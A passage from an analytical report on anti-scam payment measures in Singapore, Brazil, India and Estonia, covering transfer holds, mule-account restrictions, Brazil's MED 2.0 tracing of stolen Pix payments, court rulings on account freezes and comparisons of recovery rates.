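In October 2025, Singapore's major banks began holding transfers that drain an account, so the first halves of 2025 and 2026 fall before and after the change. Between those periods, some parts of the total rose while others fell.

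| Losses | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency sent from victims' own wallets | S$114.9m | S$65.5m | −43% |
| Emails posing as a company's boss or supplier | S$19.5m | S$57.3m | +193% |
| All other scams | S$365.8m | S$287.8m | −21% |
| Total | S$500.2m | S$410.6m | −18% |

The third row assumes that none of the company email losses were in cryptocurrency. It is the closest match to the losses the hold could have affected, because the rule covers only personal accounts and transfers through online banking. If the police later revise the 2026 total upwards by as much as they revised the 2025 one, the 21% fall will shrink to about 14%.

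Other measures could account for much of that fall. Telecoms companies limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards from February 2026. Courts could order caning for scam offences from the end of 2025, and Apple, Google and Meta had new duties to block impersonators. A delay at the bank cannot explain the 49% fall in scams that began with a phone call.

The median loss also fell by 20%, to S$1,350, and a loss of that size never triggers the hold on its own. Cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all cases. If large cases had fallen by only 14.4%, there would have been about 13% more of them in 2026. That 13% is a rough guess at the effect of measures against large transfers, though it also includes the effects of Money Lock and the extra police calls.

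The banks say their security measures prevented S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025, before the hold began. If losses continued in July at the same rate as in the first half of the year, the measures prevented about 12% of what criminals would otherwise have taken.

The seven banks introduced the hold on the same day, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The waiting periods for new payees will be easier to study if banks start them on different dates. The Monetary Authority of Singapore could then compare monthly losses per customer at banks with and without the waiting period.

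### Cash, gold and cryptocurrency

Singapore's hold does not apply to cash withdrawals at branches or ATMs. The police say some victims of official impersonation deposit cash into the criminals' accounts at ATMs, or hand cash, gold and luxury watches to couriers. Others hand over their bank cards and tell the caller their PINs. The police call these continuing trends, so they did not all begin with the hold.

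The delay model overstates savings if victims switch to cash. For example, if a 12-hour delay stops 75% of transfers but half of those victims then pay in cash, the net saving is about 38%. Nobody can yet estimate reliably how many victims switch, because the police publish no total for cash and valuables.

Payment in person is still worse for criminals than a transfer. They need a courier in the country, whom the police can arrest, and they must collect from one victim at a time. The victim may also have to face a bank clerk or a jeweller. Singapore's police are training staff at banks and precious metals dealers to recognise such customers, which makes these payments somewhat harder.

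Cryptocurrency losses fell by 43%, so victims' own wallets do not seem to have become the main substitute. The police suggest a new tracing team and public education may have helped. Their figure excludes bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency platforms, which would be counted under other scams. Singapore has begun asking cryptocurrency companies to strengthen their fraud controls. Without stronger controls, a victim could add a licensed exchange as a payee, wait 12 hours, and send the money on from there in minutes.

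## Blocking the accounts that receive stolen money

When a caller tricks someone into transferring money, the money almost always has to go to a bank account. Criminals use mule accounts held in other names, because a bank could identify them to the police if they used their own.

A gang needs far fewer accounts than it has victims. In one investigation of "digital arrest" fraud, India's Central Bureau of Investigation identified 238 victims and traced 67 accounts that had received money directly from victims, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. The transactions totaled about 800 million rupees. If victims paid into only those 67 accounts, each account received an average of about 12 million rupees from three or four people. Blocking one of them early could protect several victims, whereas a delay or a warning protects one at a time.

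Blocking an account after a complaint often comes too late. The Singapore Police Force reported freezing 923 mule accounts and seizing S$1.33 million in an operation in the first half of 2026. That is about S$1,440 per account, while the average reported scam in those months cost S$24,400.

### How criminals obtain accounts

Many mules sell or rent out their accounts. *Restricting Access To Facilities For Scam Mules* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) describes gangs buying bank accounts and phone lines from people who want quick money. The gangs want local phone lines because Singaporeans have grown suspicious of foreign numbers, and local accounts so that they can move money between banks and then abroad.

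Other account owners do not know they are handling stolen money. AMLEGALS, an Indian law firm, says that fake job offers, commission schemes and promises of a loan draw people into lending their accounts. It says this is as common as recruiting people who know what the accounts are for, but gives no data. Gangs also open accounts in stolen names, as in Ahmedabad. A better face check would stop only the accounts opened in stolen names, because a real owner passes it.

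### Why one identifier helps

Closing one account does not stop its owner from opening another. *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026), a speech by Singapore's senior minister of state for home affairs, describes a woman who received a conditional warning in 2024 for letting others use her account for scam money. She then did the same with accounts at two other banks, and one of those accounts received S$8,000 from another victim.

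A second bank can learn from the first only if it can tell that both have the same customer. Names are poor evidence because many people share the same one and spellings vary. A national number such as Brazil's CPF or Estonia's personal code shows whether the customer is the same. British banks do this without a national number. They share fraud records through a membership body called Cifas and match people by name, birth date and address, which is less exact.

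### Fraud markings in Brazil

When a bank confirms that a customer took part in a Pix fraud, it marks that person in the Pix directory. Since November 2024, the same bank has had to reject every Pix payment the person sends or receives, except returns of money, according to Banco Central do Brasil. Since September 2025, it has had to refuse the person's requests to register a new key or transfer an existing one.

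In October 2025 the central bank added a block on the payer's side. If the recipient's bank has marked the recipient, the directory no longer returns the details of the key, so a victim at any bank cannot use the key to pay into that account.

All these bans apply only at the bank that confirmed the fraud. Other banks see the marking and the type of fraud, and decide how to respond. Castro, Nasi and Libanori (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, write that the markings are meant to prevent marked people from opening new accounts and making new transactions, but the compulsory rules do not require other banks to block either. A mule with accounts at five banks could keep using four of them until those banks act.

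A bank that only suspects fraud can hold the money in the receiving account for up to 72 hours while it investigates. It must then return or release the money. Until September 2025 banks could do this only with individuals' accounts, which made company accounts more attractive to criminals.

### Singapore's Facility Restriction Framework

In Singapore the police decide whom to restrict. Since October 2025 they have been able to restrict anyone warned, fined, prosecuted or convicted for lending an account or phone line, as well as people under investigation whom they consider likely to help scammers again. These people may lose access to online banking, cards and cash machines, and may be barred from taking out new mobile lines. In April 2026 the police added a restriction on opening accounts with cryptocurrency companies.

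On 1 July 2026 they extended the framework to Singpass. A restricted person can no longer use it to open a bank account, take out a phone line or register a company. A single restriction therefore blocks Singpass sign-ups at every bank and phone company that accepts them. Goh reassured Parliament that restricted people can still open a bank account without Singpass. A determined mule could do the same, although a clerk would have a chance to ask questions.

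By 30 June 2026 the police had restricted 1,423 money mules, 1,439 phone-line mules and 53 corporate mules. They froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025, according to *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Fawzi, 2026), by an opposition member. If freezes continued at that rate, the police restricted about one money mule for every eight accounts they froze. Some mules own several accounts, and some owners may be innocent, abroad or still under investigation.

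Restrictions also cannot prevent a first offence, except by deterring people. Nearly 15% of the people who let scammers use their phone lines in 2025 were repeat offenders, who had taken out more than 11,000 lines. The other 85% or so would not have been under any restriction when they lent their first line. The share of repeat offenders should fall if the restrictions work, so it is the best figure for judging the framework.

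### The National Scams List and its errors

Singapore is also building the National Scams List, a platform on which the police and companies exchange details of suspicious accounts. In a trial, the police gave selected banks the numbers and owners of accounts linked to scams. The police say that for every account they shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. Goh described the result as one more "on average", a weaker claim that is probably more accurate. Neither statement includes the number of accounts in the trial or the share of the additional accounts that turned out to have no link to scams.

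That share matters because the government plans to repeat the process. Banks will report the accounts they find, the police will pass them on to other companies, and those companies will search again. Suppose the police begin with 1,000 real mule accounts, each account leads to one more, and each link is correct 95% of the time. Three rounds then produce 3,000 further accounts. If a wrong link leads only to more innocent people, about 50 innocent people would come under suspicion in the first round, 98 in the second and 143 in the third, or roughly 290 in total. The government could limit these errors by requiring fresh evidence at each round, such as money received from a known victim.

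### Detection and freezing in India

India's central bank has focused on software that recognises mule accounts by their behaviour. Its subsidiary, the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, built MuleHunter.AI for banks in 2024, according to the Reserve Bank of India. The hub is also working on a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, which would give information to the bank sending a payment. In May 2026 the hub signed a data-sharing agreement with the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre.

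The most visible measure is still freezing accounts that the stolen money reached, which banks do after a victim complains to the national cybercrime portal or helpline. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank to prepare, within four weeks, a standard procedure for mule accounts and accounts linked to cyber fraud.

| | Brazil | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bank that confirms the fraud | The police | The police, or a bank acting on an alert |
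| What the owner loses | All Pix payments at that bank | Online banking, cards, cash machines, new phone lines and some uses of Singpass | The account, or the disputed part of the balance |
| Effect elsewhere | Other banks see the marking and decide for themselves | The restrictions apply at many companies | Freezes can reach people further along the chain |

Estonia's personal code is a suitable identifier, but a bank also needs a legal basis for telling another bank about a customer. From July 2027, an EU anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers. A bank that receives this information must assess it before making a decision that affects the customer. This protects the customer better than automatically binding every bank to one bank's conclusion, but it is slower.

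### The name shown to the payer

A payer who sees the real owner's name may notice that the account does not belong to the police or a supplier. PayNow let customers choose a nickname, which scammers used to pose as trustworthy people or organisations, until Singapore's banks ended nicknames for retail customers on 6 June 2026. Brazil's rule that the name on a Pix key must match the tax register serves the same purpose. Brazilian banks must also delete the keys of anyone whose tax registration is irregular.

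In the European check, by contrast, the payer types the name. The payer's bank then reports a match, a near match, no match or that it could not check, and for a near match it shows the payer the correct name. The payer can still send the money whatever the result.

Checking the payee's name against the account is a good defence against a false invoice, where the payer enters a real supplier's name but the account belongs to somebody else. It is weaker against a caller, who can dictate the mule's real name and say it belongs to the officer in charge of the "safety account". In Brazil and Singapore, the payer sees the account holder's name on the screen and the caller has to explain it, which is a little harder.

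Criminals can also register a company with an official-sounding name, which would pass any name check. Singapore's police reported in 2025 that companies were registering more of the phone lines used in scams, so the ban on registering companies through Singpass usefully adds to the end of nicknames.

### Innocent owners in India's courts

Stolen money can reach people who have done nothing wrong, such as a shopkeeper whose customer pays with it. Indian courts have ruled in many such cases on how much money can be frozen, who can order the freeze and how long it can last.

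A freeze can cover far more money than is in dispute. *MP High Court Issues Guidelines Against Mechanical Freezing Of Entire Bank Accounts* (Pahwa, 2026) describes a freeze over a suspected 980 rupees (about €10) that covered 25 million rupees of legitimate money. The Allahabad High Court has since ruled that a hold cannot exceed the disputed amount (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*). The Rajasthan High Court has issued its own guidelines against "indiscriminate" freezing (Prasad, 2026, *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts*).

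Banks could use an account's history to decide how much to hold. For a business with years of ordinary trade, it is fair to hold only the disputed amount. That limit works badly for a mule account, where the rest of the balance may belong to victims who have not yet complained. If someone opened the account last month and has since passed on nearly everything it received, a full block for a few days is reasonable.

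Indian courts disagree about who may order a freeze. SCC Online (2026) reports a Delhi High Court ruling that investigators cannot freeze an account under their general power to seize property, and that only a magistrate can order it. The court added that a business's accounts cannot lawfully be frozen solely because a customer may have committed an offence. The Gujarat High Court accepted that investigators have the power but criticised a freeze that named no suspected amount, according to LiveLaw's *Freezing Bank Account Without Proving Account Holder's Involvement In Criminal Case* (2026). The Delhi rule protects better against mistaken freezes, but a gang can empty an account in minutes, so a magistrate's order will usually come too late unless the bank can hold the money in the meantime.

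Under the Kerala High Court's guidelines, a bank with reason to suspect transactions may freeze outgoing payments without notice, but must then tell the customer and give its reasons, according to Chambers and Partners' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026). A short hold by the bank followed by a magistrate's decision would combine speed with independent review.

Freezes can also last indefinitely. The Telangana High Court held that portal alerts and informal messages cannot justify an indefinite freeze (Tangri, 2026, *'Money In Bank Account Is Property Of Account Holder'*). In October 2026, the Kerala High Court told Axis Bank to let a cybercrime victim use and close her account despite a demand for 11.6 million rupees against it (Jennath, 2026, *Kerala High Court Allows Cybercrime Victim To Use Bank Account*).

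People whose details criminals have misused can therefore also have their accounts frozen indefinitely. In November the Allahabad High Court asked the central government to find a solution (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing*).

Few people with a small balance can afford to go to a High Court. The Home Ministry's January 2026 procedure created a complaints system for frozen accounts, which covered 123,590 branches of 69 banks by August. The Supreme Court wants courts to encourage people to use the system before they sue, without taking away their right to sue.

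### Weak appeals in Singapore

Singapore's Parliament passed a law on 9 September 2026 that widens police powers over accounts, according to Sun's *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (2026). Under the *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026), the law takes effect on a date the minister appoints.

The police will be able to order a company to disable an account for 30 days if they suspect that somebody has used it or will use it for a scam. They can extend the order once, by up to 30 days. When he introduced the Bill, Goh said this was a lower threshold than in existing law, so that the police can act before any money is stolen. The police will also be able to order companies to limit a person's services for up to three years. First-time mules will generally face one year of these limits.

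Members of Parliament voiced concern about the risk to innocent people, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). Affected people can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, who may pass the case to a senior officer. One member asked for an independent appeal channel. Goh promised more details before the powers take effect and warned that gangs may coach mules on how to appeal.

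Somebody who loses a bank account has at least as much at stake as the operator of a blocked website, and the government already accepts independent review of website blocks. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the operator can take the case to a tribunal made up of a judge or magistrate.

Appeals are weaker still when a company acts on its own. The new law protects a company from civil liability if it uses shared police information, in good faith and with reasonable care, to disable an account for up to 30 days. The company then reviews its own decision. The police will not tell people that their details have been shared, because that would alert real mules. An innocent person could therefore have trouble at a bank, a phone company and a cryptocurrency exchange in the same week without learning that all three had received the same police information.

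Older powers to freeze accounts have fewer limits. According to Fawzi, police freezes under Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code have no maximum length, no automatic review and no appeal mechanism. The owner can ask a court to release money only for necessities such as rent and food.

Singapore does more to protect access to basic services. People under service restrictions can still use a bank counter and receive salaries, and they keep Singpass for healthcare, voting and retirement savings. The owner of a disabled account can ask the police for living expenses. In 2025, major banks offered nearly 8,300 limited accounts to people whose ordinary accounts they had closed. From October 2026, local banks were to offer a basic account to almost every affected citizen or permanent resident. Fawzi wanted the guarantee to also cover foreign workers, who may have no family nearby to lend them money.

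### Missing error rates

No published rate of wrongful blocking is known for Brazil's markings, India's mule-detection software or Singapore's restrictions. Goh said the government would consider publishing figures on orders and appeals. He also reported that the police had received six requests for reconsideration after more than 70,000 orders to block websites in 2026. The number of requests does not measure mistakes, because an innocent person may not know how to object and a scammer has little reason to try.

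India may be the first country to offer a partial measure of how often accounts are frozen wrongly. Its Supreme Court asked for figures, by state and bank, on complaints about frozen accounts and how many the authorities had resolved. To calculate an error rate, the government would also need to publish the total number of freezes and the share it lifted because the owner was innocent. A random check of blocked accounts would be better, since it would include owners who never complained.

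### Mules abroad

A national identifier does little to help block accounts in other countries. Most of the money that the Estonian Artists' Association lost went abroad, where Estonian personal codes don't identify account holders. Criminals can also recruit foreigners to open local accounts. A foreign worker who sells a Singaporean account before going home will be little affected by losing access to Singpass.

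International police operations can block some of these accounts. In a joint operation in the first half of 2026, ten jurisdictions, including Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong, froze more than 101,000 accounts and arrested 3,000 people. They froze about 34 accounts for every arrest.

The European name check is the measure that already works across borders for Estonians, because the payer's bank checks the name with the recipient's bank even when that bank is in another euro country. It can show that a supplier's supposed new account in Spain belongs to someone else, but not that the owner has already received stolen money.

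## Tracing and returning stolen money

Blocking a mule account protects people who have not yet paid into it. Recovering money for earlier victims is difficult because an instant payment is final and the recipient can spend the money within seconds.

If the payer could undo an instant payment a week later, the loss would fall on whoever held the money by then, perhaps a shop that had sold the recipient a phone. Finality protects the shop, but it also means that any "reversal" is a new payment in the opposite direction, which somebody has to fund.

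### Four meanings of "reversible"

| Meaning | What happens | Who supplies the money | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall request | The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank to send the money back | The recipient | The recipient refuses or has gone |
| Freeze on arrival | The recipient's bank holds the money before its customer can spend it | The receiving account | The bank notices nothing suspicious |
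| Return from what remains | Banks take back whatever is left after a fraud report | The receiving accounts | The accounts are empty |
| Refund | A bank pays the victim from its own funds | The bank | The rules do not require it |

Estonian banks depend mainly on recall requests to recover euro transfers. The payer's bank can send one for fraud up to 13 months after the transfer, and the recipient's bank has 15 working days to answer. Criminals can empty an account in minutes, so a recall works better for honest mistakes than for theft.

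Brazil freezes stolen money and repays victims from what remains. Pix recipients can also send money back voluntarily within 90 days, but a fraudster has no reason to do so.

### Brazil's Special Return Mechanism

The Special Return Mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials MED, has existed since 2021. It lets a bank take money from a customer's account without asking permission each time. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, every customer's contract must allow this, and a bank must close the account of anyone who refuses the clause.

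MED covers both authorised and unauthorised fraud, so a victim can claim even after approving the payment with a password or fingerprint. It also covers payments made under threat, but not payments sent to the wrong recipient by mistake or purchases that disappointed the buyer. Unlike a disputed card charge, a Pix payment is returned only if the recipient's bank accepts that its customer committed fraud.

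Under the old version of Brazil's Special Refund Mechanism (MED), banks could freeze only the first account that received the money. They recovered an average of 9.3% of the disputed value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). *Contribution to MED 2.0* (2024), by the Brazilian consumer group Idec, cites a study by the security company Silverguard in which 89% of refund requests failed because the account had no money or no longer existed.

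The new version, MED 2.0, follows the money into later accounts.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fraud | The victim | 80 days after the payment |
| Open a recovery case in the Pix directory | The victim's bank | 30 minutes after the report, in 95% of cases |
| Trace the money and notify the banks on its path | The directory | Automatic |
| Freeze the requested amount | Each receiving bank | Immediately |
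| Decide whether the customer committed fraud | Each receiving bank | 7 days |
| Start the returns | The victim's bank | 72 hours after the reviews end |
| Send the money back | Each receiving bank in turn | 6 hours each, in 99% of cases |

The victim's bank must open the case before judging the complaint or asking for a police report, because any delay gives the criminals time to move the money. If a receiving bank finds less than the requested amount, it freezes what is there and any money that arrives during its review, up to the requested amount. If banks must be asked about five accounts in turn, the whole procedure can take a little over 11 days.

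A victim can still lose frozen money during those days. If the victim's bank misses the 72-hour limit, the directory closes the case and the other banks release what they have frozen. Nobody can open a second case for the same payment. A court order against the account holder also takes priority over a MED freeze, so the stolen money may go to one of the holder's creditors instead of the victim.

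### The 72-hour hold

Banks can place the 72-hour hold on suspicious payments without a complaint. The central bank recommends that they regularly check how many fraud markings their customers have and automatically hold money sent to those with many.

This hold can help victims who do not yet know they have been deceived, but only if the bank holds the right payments. In the model used earlier for payment delays, if half of victims realise within 24 hours, 88% realise within 72 hours.

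An honest recipient can return the whole payment during the hold. The payer can then pay another way, for example if a seller will not release a car until the money is available.

### A theft of R$1,000, account by account

In the central bank's example, a victim sends R$1,000 to a fraudster, who spreads it among mule accounts at several banks. The directory traces the payments, selects the most likely paths and sends the banks return requests one at a time.

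| Account, in order of request | Frozen | Returned | Total returned so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's account | R$0 | R$0 | R$0 |
| First mule account | R$200 | R$200 | R$200 |
| Second mule account | R$0 | R$0 | R$200 |
| Third mule account | R$50 | R$50 | R$250 |
| Fourth mule account | R$800 | R$750 | R$1,000 |

The victim gets everything back in the new version, whereas the old one would have stopped at the fraudster's empty account and returned nothing. The last bank has frozen R$800, but the directory requests only the R$750 still missing.

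The result depends heavily on that last account. If its owner had withdrawn the R$800 in cash, the victim would have recovered R$250. The example therefore illustrates the procedure, not typical results.

The directory also finds payments of R$8,000 and R$200 leaving the mule accounts but does not select them. On another path, one bank rejects its notice. This cuts off an account further along, even though that account's own bank has confirmed fraud there, because banks can take money back only through an unbroken chain of confirmed frauds. Since June 2026, the directory has automatically cancelled notices cut off in this way, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual Operacional do Diretório de Identificadores de Contas Transacionais (DICT)* (2026).

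### Limits on tracing

Four settings limit the trace: the number of steps, the total number of payments, the smallest payment it follows, and the longest time money may stay in an account before moving on. The central bank's 2025 presentation lists these settings but not their values.

A 2024 proposal would have ignored payments below R$200 and money that stayed in an account for more than ten days. Idec objected that 75% of Pix payments were below R$200 and that, by the proposal's own account, the limits would exclude a significant share of frauds. It also noted that R$200 was a large sum for someone on the monthly minimum wage of R$1,412.

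A R$200 minimum would probably exclude far less fraud by value than by number of cases, because small frauds account for little of the money. A more serious problem is that criminals could split their transfers. A criminal could move R$1,000 out of the first account in six payments of under R$200, and the trace would miss all of it. Moving R$10,000 that way would take at least 51 payments, which the bank could notice. The central bank's example includes a payment of R$150, which the proposed minimum would have excluded.

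The time window is a smaller weakness. A criminal who waited 11 days would escape the trace, but a bank could freeze the account holding the money during that time. Waiting would work mainly against victims who report late, as many victims of investment scams do.

Limiting the number of steps and payments traced keeps the work manageable. If every account passed its money on in five payments, the fifth layer would contain 625 payments, and banks would have to review each one within seven days. A wider trace would also freeze the money of more people who had done nothing wrong.

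The trace also used to miss transfers between two customers of the same bank, because the central settlement system does not process them. Banks have had to report these transfers to the central bank since November 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026).

### Results since May 2026

MED 2.0 became mandatory on 2 February 2026, but the central bank scheduled deeper tracing for 11 May. Until then, the directory traced only the victim's original payment. A comparison of results before and after February would therefore mostly be between two versions of the same limited search.

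The central bank clarified in August that tracing through several layers had been in operation since 11 May, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores* (2026). The bank does not appear to have published a recovery rate for the months since. In March it was still designing indicators to measure the new version's effectiveness.

A final figure for June, the first full month of deeper tracing, would not be available until December. A victim who paid on 30 June could report the fraud until 18 September and receive a return in late September, which the recipient could then contest until about 18 December. A provisional figure could come much sooner, because stolen money is usually moved too quickly for late claims to succeed.

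The most informative figure would be the share of returned money that came from beyond the first account. It would measure what tracing adds, because the old version would not have reached that money. Since 10 August each notice has shown which layer its payment belongs to, so the central bank should be able to calculate this share.

Comparing recovery rates before and after in-app claims began in October 2025 could mislead, because the change may have affected who files claims. If the new claims include more commercial disputes or mistaken claims, the recovery rate will fall even if banks return more money to real victims. The central bank began reviewing the in-app process in March 2026, partly to prevent misuse.

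### Recovery rates that measure different things

In the first half of 2026, Singapore's anti-scam centre froze more than S$97.7 million in the accounts and wallets of scammers and mules, equal to 24% of reported losses. The centre counts this money as "recovered", but according to a footnote from the Singapore Police Force, the figure does not refer to money returned to victims, so it is not directly comparable with Brazil's 9.3%.

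The two rates would be equal if 39% of Singapore's frozen money eventually reached victims. If less did, Singapore would be returning a smaller share of reported losses than the share of disputed payments Brazil returned under the old MED. In an example from Brazil's central bank, banks froze at least R$1,050 after a theft of R$1,000, which shows how far the two measures can differ.

India's Home Ministry describes the money that banks freeze after complaints to its 1930 helpline as "saved", although victims have usually needed a court order to get it back. The ministry counted about 55 billion rupees of this money from 2021 to July 2025. That is about 13% of the roughly 420 billion rupees in losses reported for 2021, 2023, 2024 and half of 2025, and including 2022 would lower the rate further. Dividing by the 2024 loss of 228 billion alone gives 24%, the same as Singapore's rate, but this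 compares more than four years of freezes with one year of losses.

Estonia has no known national recovery rate. Hekotek recovered less than 38% of the €1.6 million that criminals took from it. That was a single large theft that banks and police pursued urgently, so it is a poor guide to how much victims recover after an ordinary scam call.

| Country and period | Money or cases counted | Divided by | Rate |
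|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | Requests refunded | Requests filed | 9% |
| Brazil, 2025 | Value recovered | Value disputed through MED | 9.3% |
| Singapore, January–June 2026 | Value frozen | All reported scam losses | 24% |
| India, 2021 to mid-2025 | Value "saved" | Reported losses, without 2022 | 13% |
| Estonia, Hekotek only | Value recovered | Value stolen | Under 38% |

Even Brazil's two rates, 9% and 9.3%, are not directly comparable, because one is the share of requests refunded and the other is the share of money returned. If one victim loses R$100 and another loses R$10,000, and banks refund only the first, they have refunded half of the requests but only about 1% of the money. The similar rates therefore do not show that recovery stayed the same between 2023 and 2025.

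The denominators also cover different losses. Singapore's include cash, gold and cryptocurrency, which a bank cannot freeze. Excluding cryptocurrency, the police froze S$89.7 million of S$345.1 million, or 26%. Brazil's denominator leaves out anyone who never filed a claim, and Idec cites a 2023 finding that nine in ten Brazilians did not know what MED was. If victims disputed only half of what they lost, banks would have returned about 4.7% of the stolen money.

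Surveys could help estimate the missing claims. One by the polling institute Datafolha and the Brazilian Forum on Public Security put a year's losses from Pix scams and fake payment slips at R$25.5 billion, according to O Popular. Using that total to correct the 9.3% would require subtracting the losses from fake slips and knowing the value of disputed payments, which the central bank has not published.

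A fair comparison between countries would measure how much of the money lost to fraudulent payments in one quarter had been returned to victims 180 days later. Each country would report bank transfers, cryptocurrency and cash separately, and would exclude money blocked before it left victims' accounts. Singapore's police estimate that they prevented S$127.1 million of losses in the first half of 2026. Counting that amount as both lost and recovered would raise the country's recovery rate from 24% to 42%, even though no more money had been returned to victims.

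### Late reports and competing victims

Victims have 80 days to report a Pix fraud, but the chance of recovery is probably highest in the first minutes. The bank used by the Estonian Artists' Association raised the alarm after eight days, and most of the money went abroad, where a national directory could not have traced it.

Faster reporting helps victims as a group only if it lets banks freeze money that would otherwise have left the account. When several victims' money is in one account, a quick claim by one may reduce what remains for another. The central bank lets each bank decide which claim receives newly arriving money. Dividing it in proportion to each victim's loss would be fairer, but banks would first have to wait for other victims to come forward.

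### Cash and cryptocurrency exits

Tracing works as long as the money stays within Pix. A cash withdrawal ends the trail, and so does a cryptocurrency purchase unless the exchange can still freeze the buyer's assets.

A rough model shows how much these exits matter. Suppose that each account still holds a share *r* of the money it received when its bank freezes it. Of the money that has moved on, a share *x* leaves Pix at each step. If the directory can trace *n* accounts in a row, banks recover this share of the theft:

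*r* × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹), where *q* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*)

The table uses the old version's 9.3% for *r*.

| Share leaving Pix at each step | 1 account | 3 accounts | 5 accounts | No limit on accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 25% | 39% | 100% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% | 27% | 34% |
| 50% | 9% | 15% | 17% | 17% |

If half of the money leaves at each step, tracing beyond the third account adds almost nothing, and Brazil would gain more from slowing cash withdrawals or holding funds at cryptocurrency exchanges. If little leaves, deeper tracing is worth the extra reviews. The model probably understates recovery from later accounts, because money that arrives there later has had less time to move on.

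In Singapore, stolen cryptocurrency appears harder to recover than other stolen money. The police froze just over S$8 million of it in the first half of 2026, while S$65.5 million left victims' wallets. That is about 12%, less than half the rate for other money. Some of the frozen cryptocurrency may have begun as bank transfers, so the true rate could be lower.

### Honest sellers in the chain

If a mule uses stolen money to buy a phone from an honest seller, the new version may notify the seller's bank, which must immediately freeze funds up to the price of the phone. The old version stopped tracing at the mule.

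Brazil's rules protect honest sellers who were paid with stolen money. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026) has a diagram in which banks return money from two mules but not from the sellers those mules had paid. Each seller's bank reviews the notice, rejects it and releases the money.

A seller can still go without the money for up to seven days, which is a serious problem for a small business that has to pay suppliers. The freeze covers only the disputed amount, unlike some freezes in India. Banks could reduce the harm further by reviewing established businesses first, since a shop with an invoice and years of ordinary sales is easy to clear.

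The protection depends on the seller's bank reviewing each notice properly. Approving every notice would save staff time but take money from innocent customers, while rejecting every notice would protect fraudsters along with innocent customers and may leave the bank liable for the victim's loss. The central bank could detect both practices by publishing each bank's acceptance rate and checking a random sample of its decisions.

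### False claims

A claim triggers a freeze before anyone checks it, so criminals have an incentive to file false ones. O Popular describes the "wrong Pix" scam, in which a criminal sends money to a stranger, says it was a mistake and asks for it back. After the stranger returns the money in a new payment, the criminal reports the original payment as fraud and receives the money again through MED. If the original payment was R$500, the stranger loses R$500 overall.

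MED does not cover mistaken payments, so the criminal has to lie and report the payment as fraud. The stranger's bank should discover the lie in its seven-day review, but it may see a payment reported as fraud and a separate payment out of the account, as it would with a mule's account.

The safest response is to use the return function in the banking app, which links the refund to the original payment. The stranger's bank can then see that the money has already gone back, and the rules require it to reject the claim. This also protects a stranger whom a criminal is using as an unwitting mule, because the money returns to the account it came from, while the criminal may ask for it to go elsewhere.

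Recipients can contest a fraudulent return. On 1 September 2026 the central bank extended the period for doing so from 30 to 80 days, to protect shopkeepers from a scam that made them lose money twice, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026). Recipients now have 80 days from the return, the same length of time that payers have from the payment.

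The payer's bank must open a fraud claim immediately, while the recipient's bank may examine a challenge first. This review makes repeated false challenges harder, but it also gives a dishonest payer time to move the returned money. If the payer's account is empty when the freeze arrives, the honest recipient is in the same position as any fraud victim whose money has already been moved, and the rules do not generally require a bank to cover the loss.

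If both periods run in full, the money could still change hands about 180 days after the original payment. A shop that keeps its invoices, delivery records and messages for only a month or two may therefore be unable to defend itself.

If a payer's bank finds that its customer filed a claim in bad faith, it must give that customer a fraud marking. This penalty will deter criminals who file claims in their own names more than those who use mule accounts, because the marking falls on the mule when a mule account is used.

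## Deciding who bears the loss

Tracing usually recovers only a small part of the stolen money. Who bears the rest normally depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a criminal made the payment, the bank has to restore the account because it paid out money without its customer's order. If the customer made it, the bank was following an order, and the customer can only claim against a criminal who has disappeared. The United Kingdom has overridden this rule by law, and the EU is about to do so for one kind of impersonation.

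### Where the distinction breaks down

The distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments is least clear when a caller persuades a victim to enter a PIN to cancel a payment, and the PIN instead approves one. The victim can argue that they never agreed to the payment, even though the bank holds a valid signature. A customer who believes the same caller and sends the money in person cannot argue this.

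When a criminal uses a deepfake of a customer's face to make a payment, the payment is plainly unauthorised, but the bank's log shows a successful face check, just as it would if the customer had made the payment and later lied about it. In the earlier illustration of 10 million face checks a day, ten impostors got through. If one genuine customer in a million later falsely denied a payment, that would add about ten more disputes a day, and only about half of the people disputing a payment would be telling the truth. The bank cannot tell from the log which ones they are, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what.

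Refund rules also contain little about debts taken out by fraudsters. The Ahmedabad gang borrowed money in its victim's name, so no payment left an account he knew about. A victim in his position has to persuade the lender or a court that the loan contract is not theirs.

### The United Kingdom's mandatory refunds

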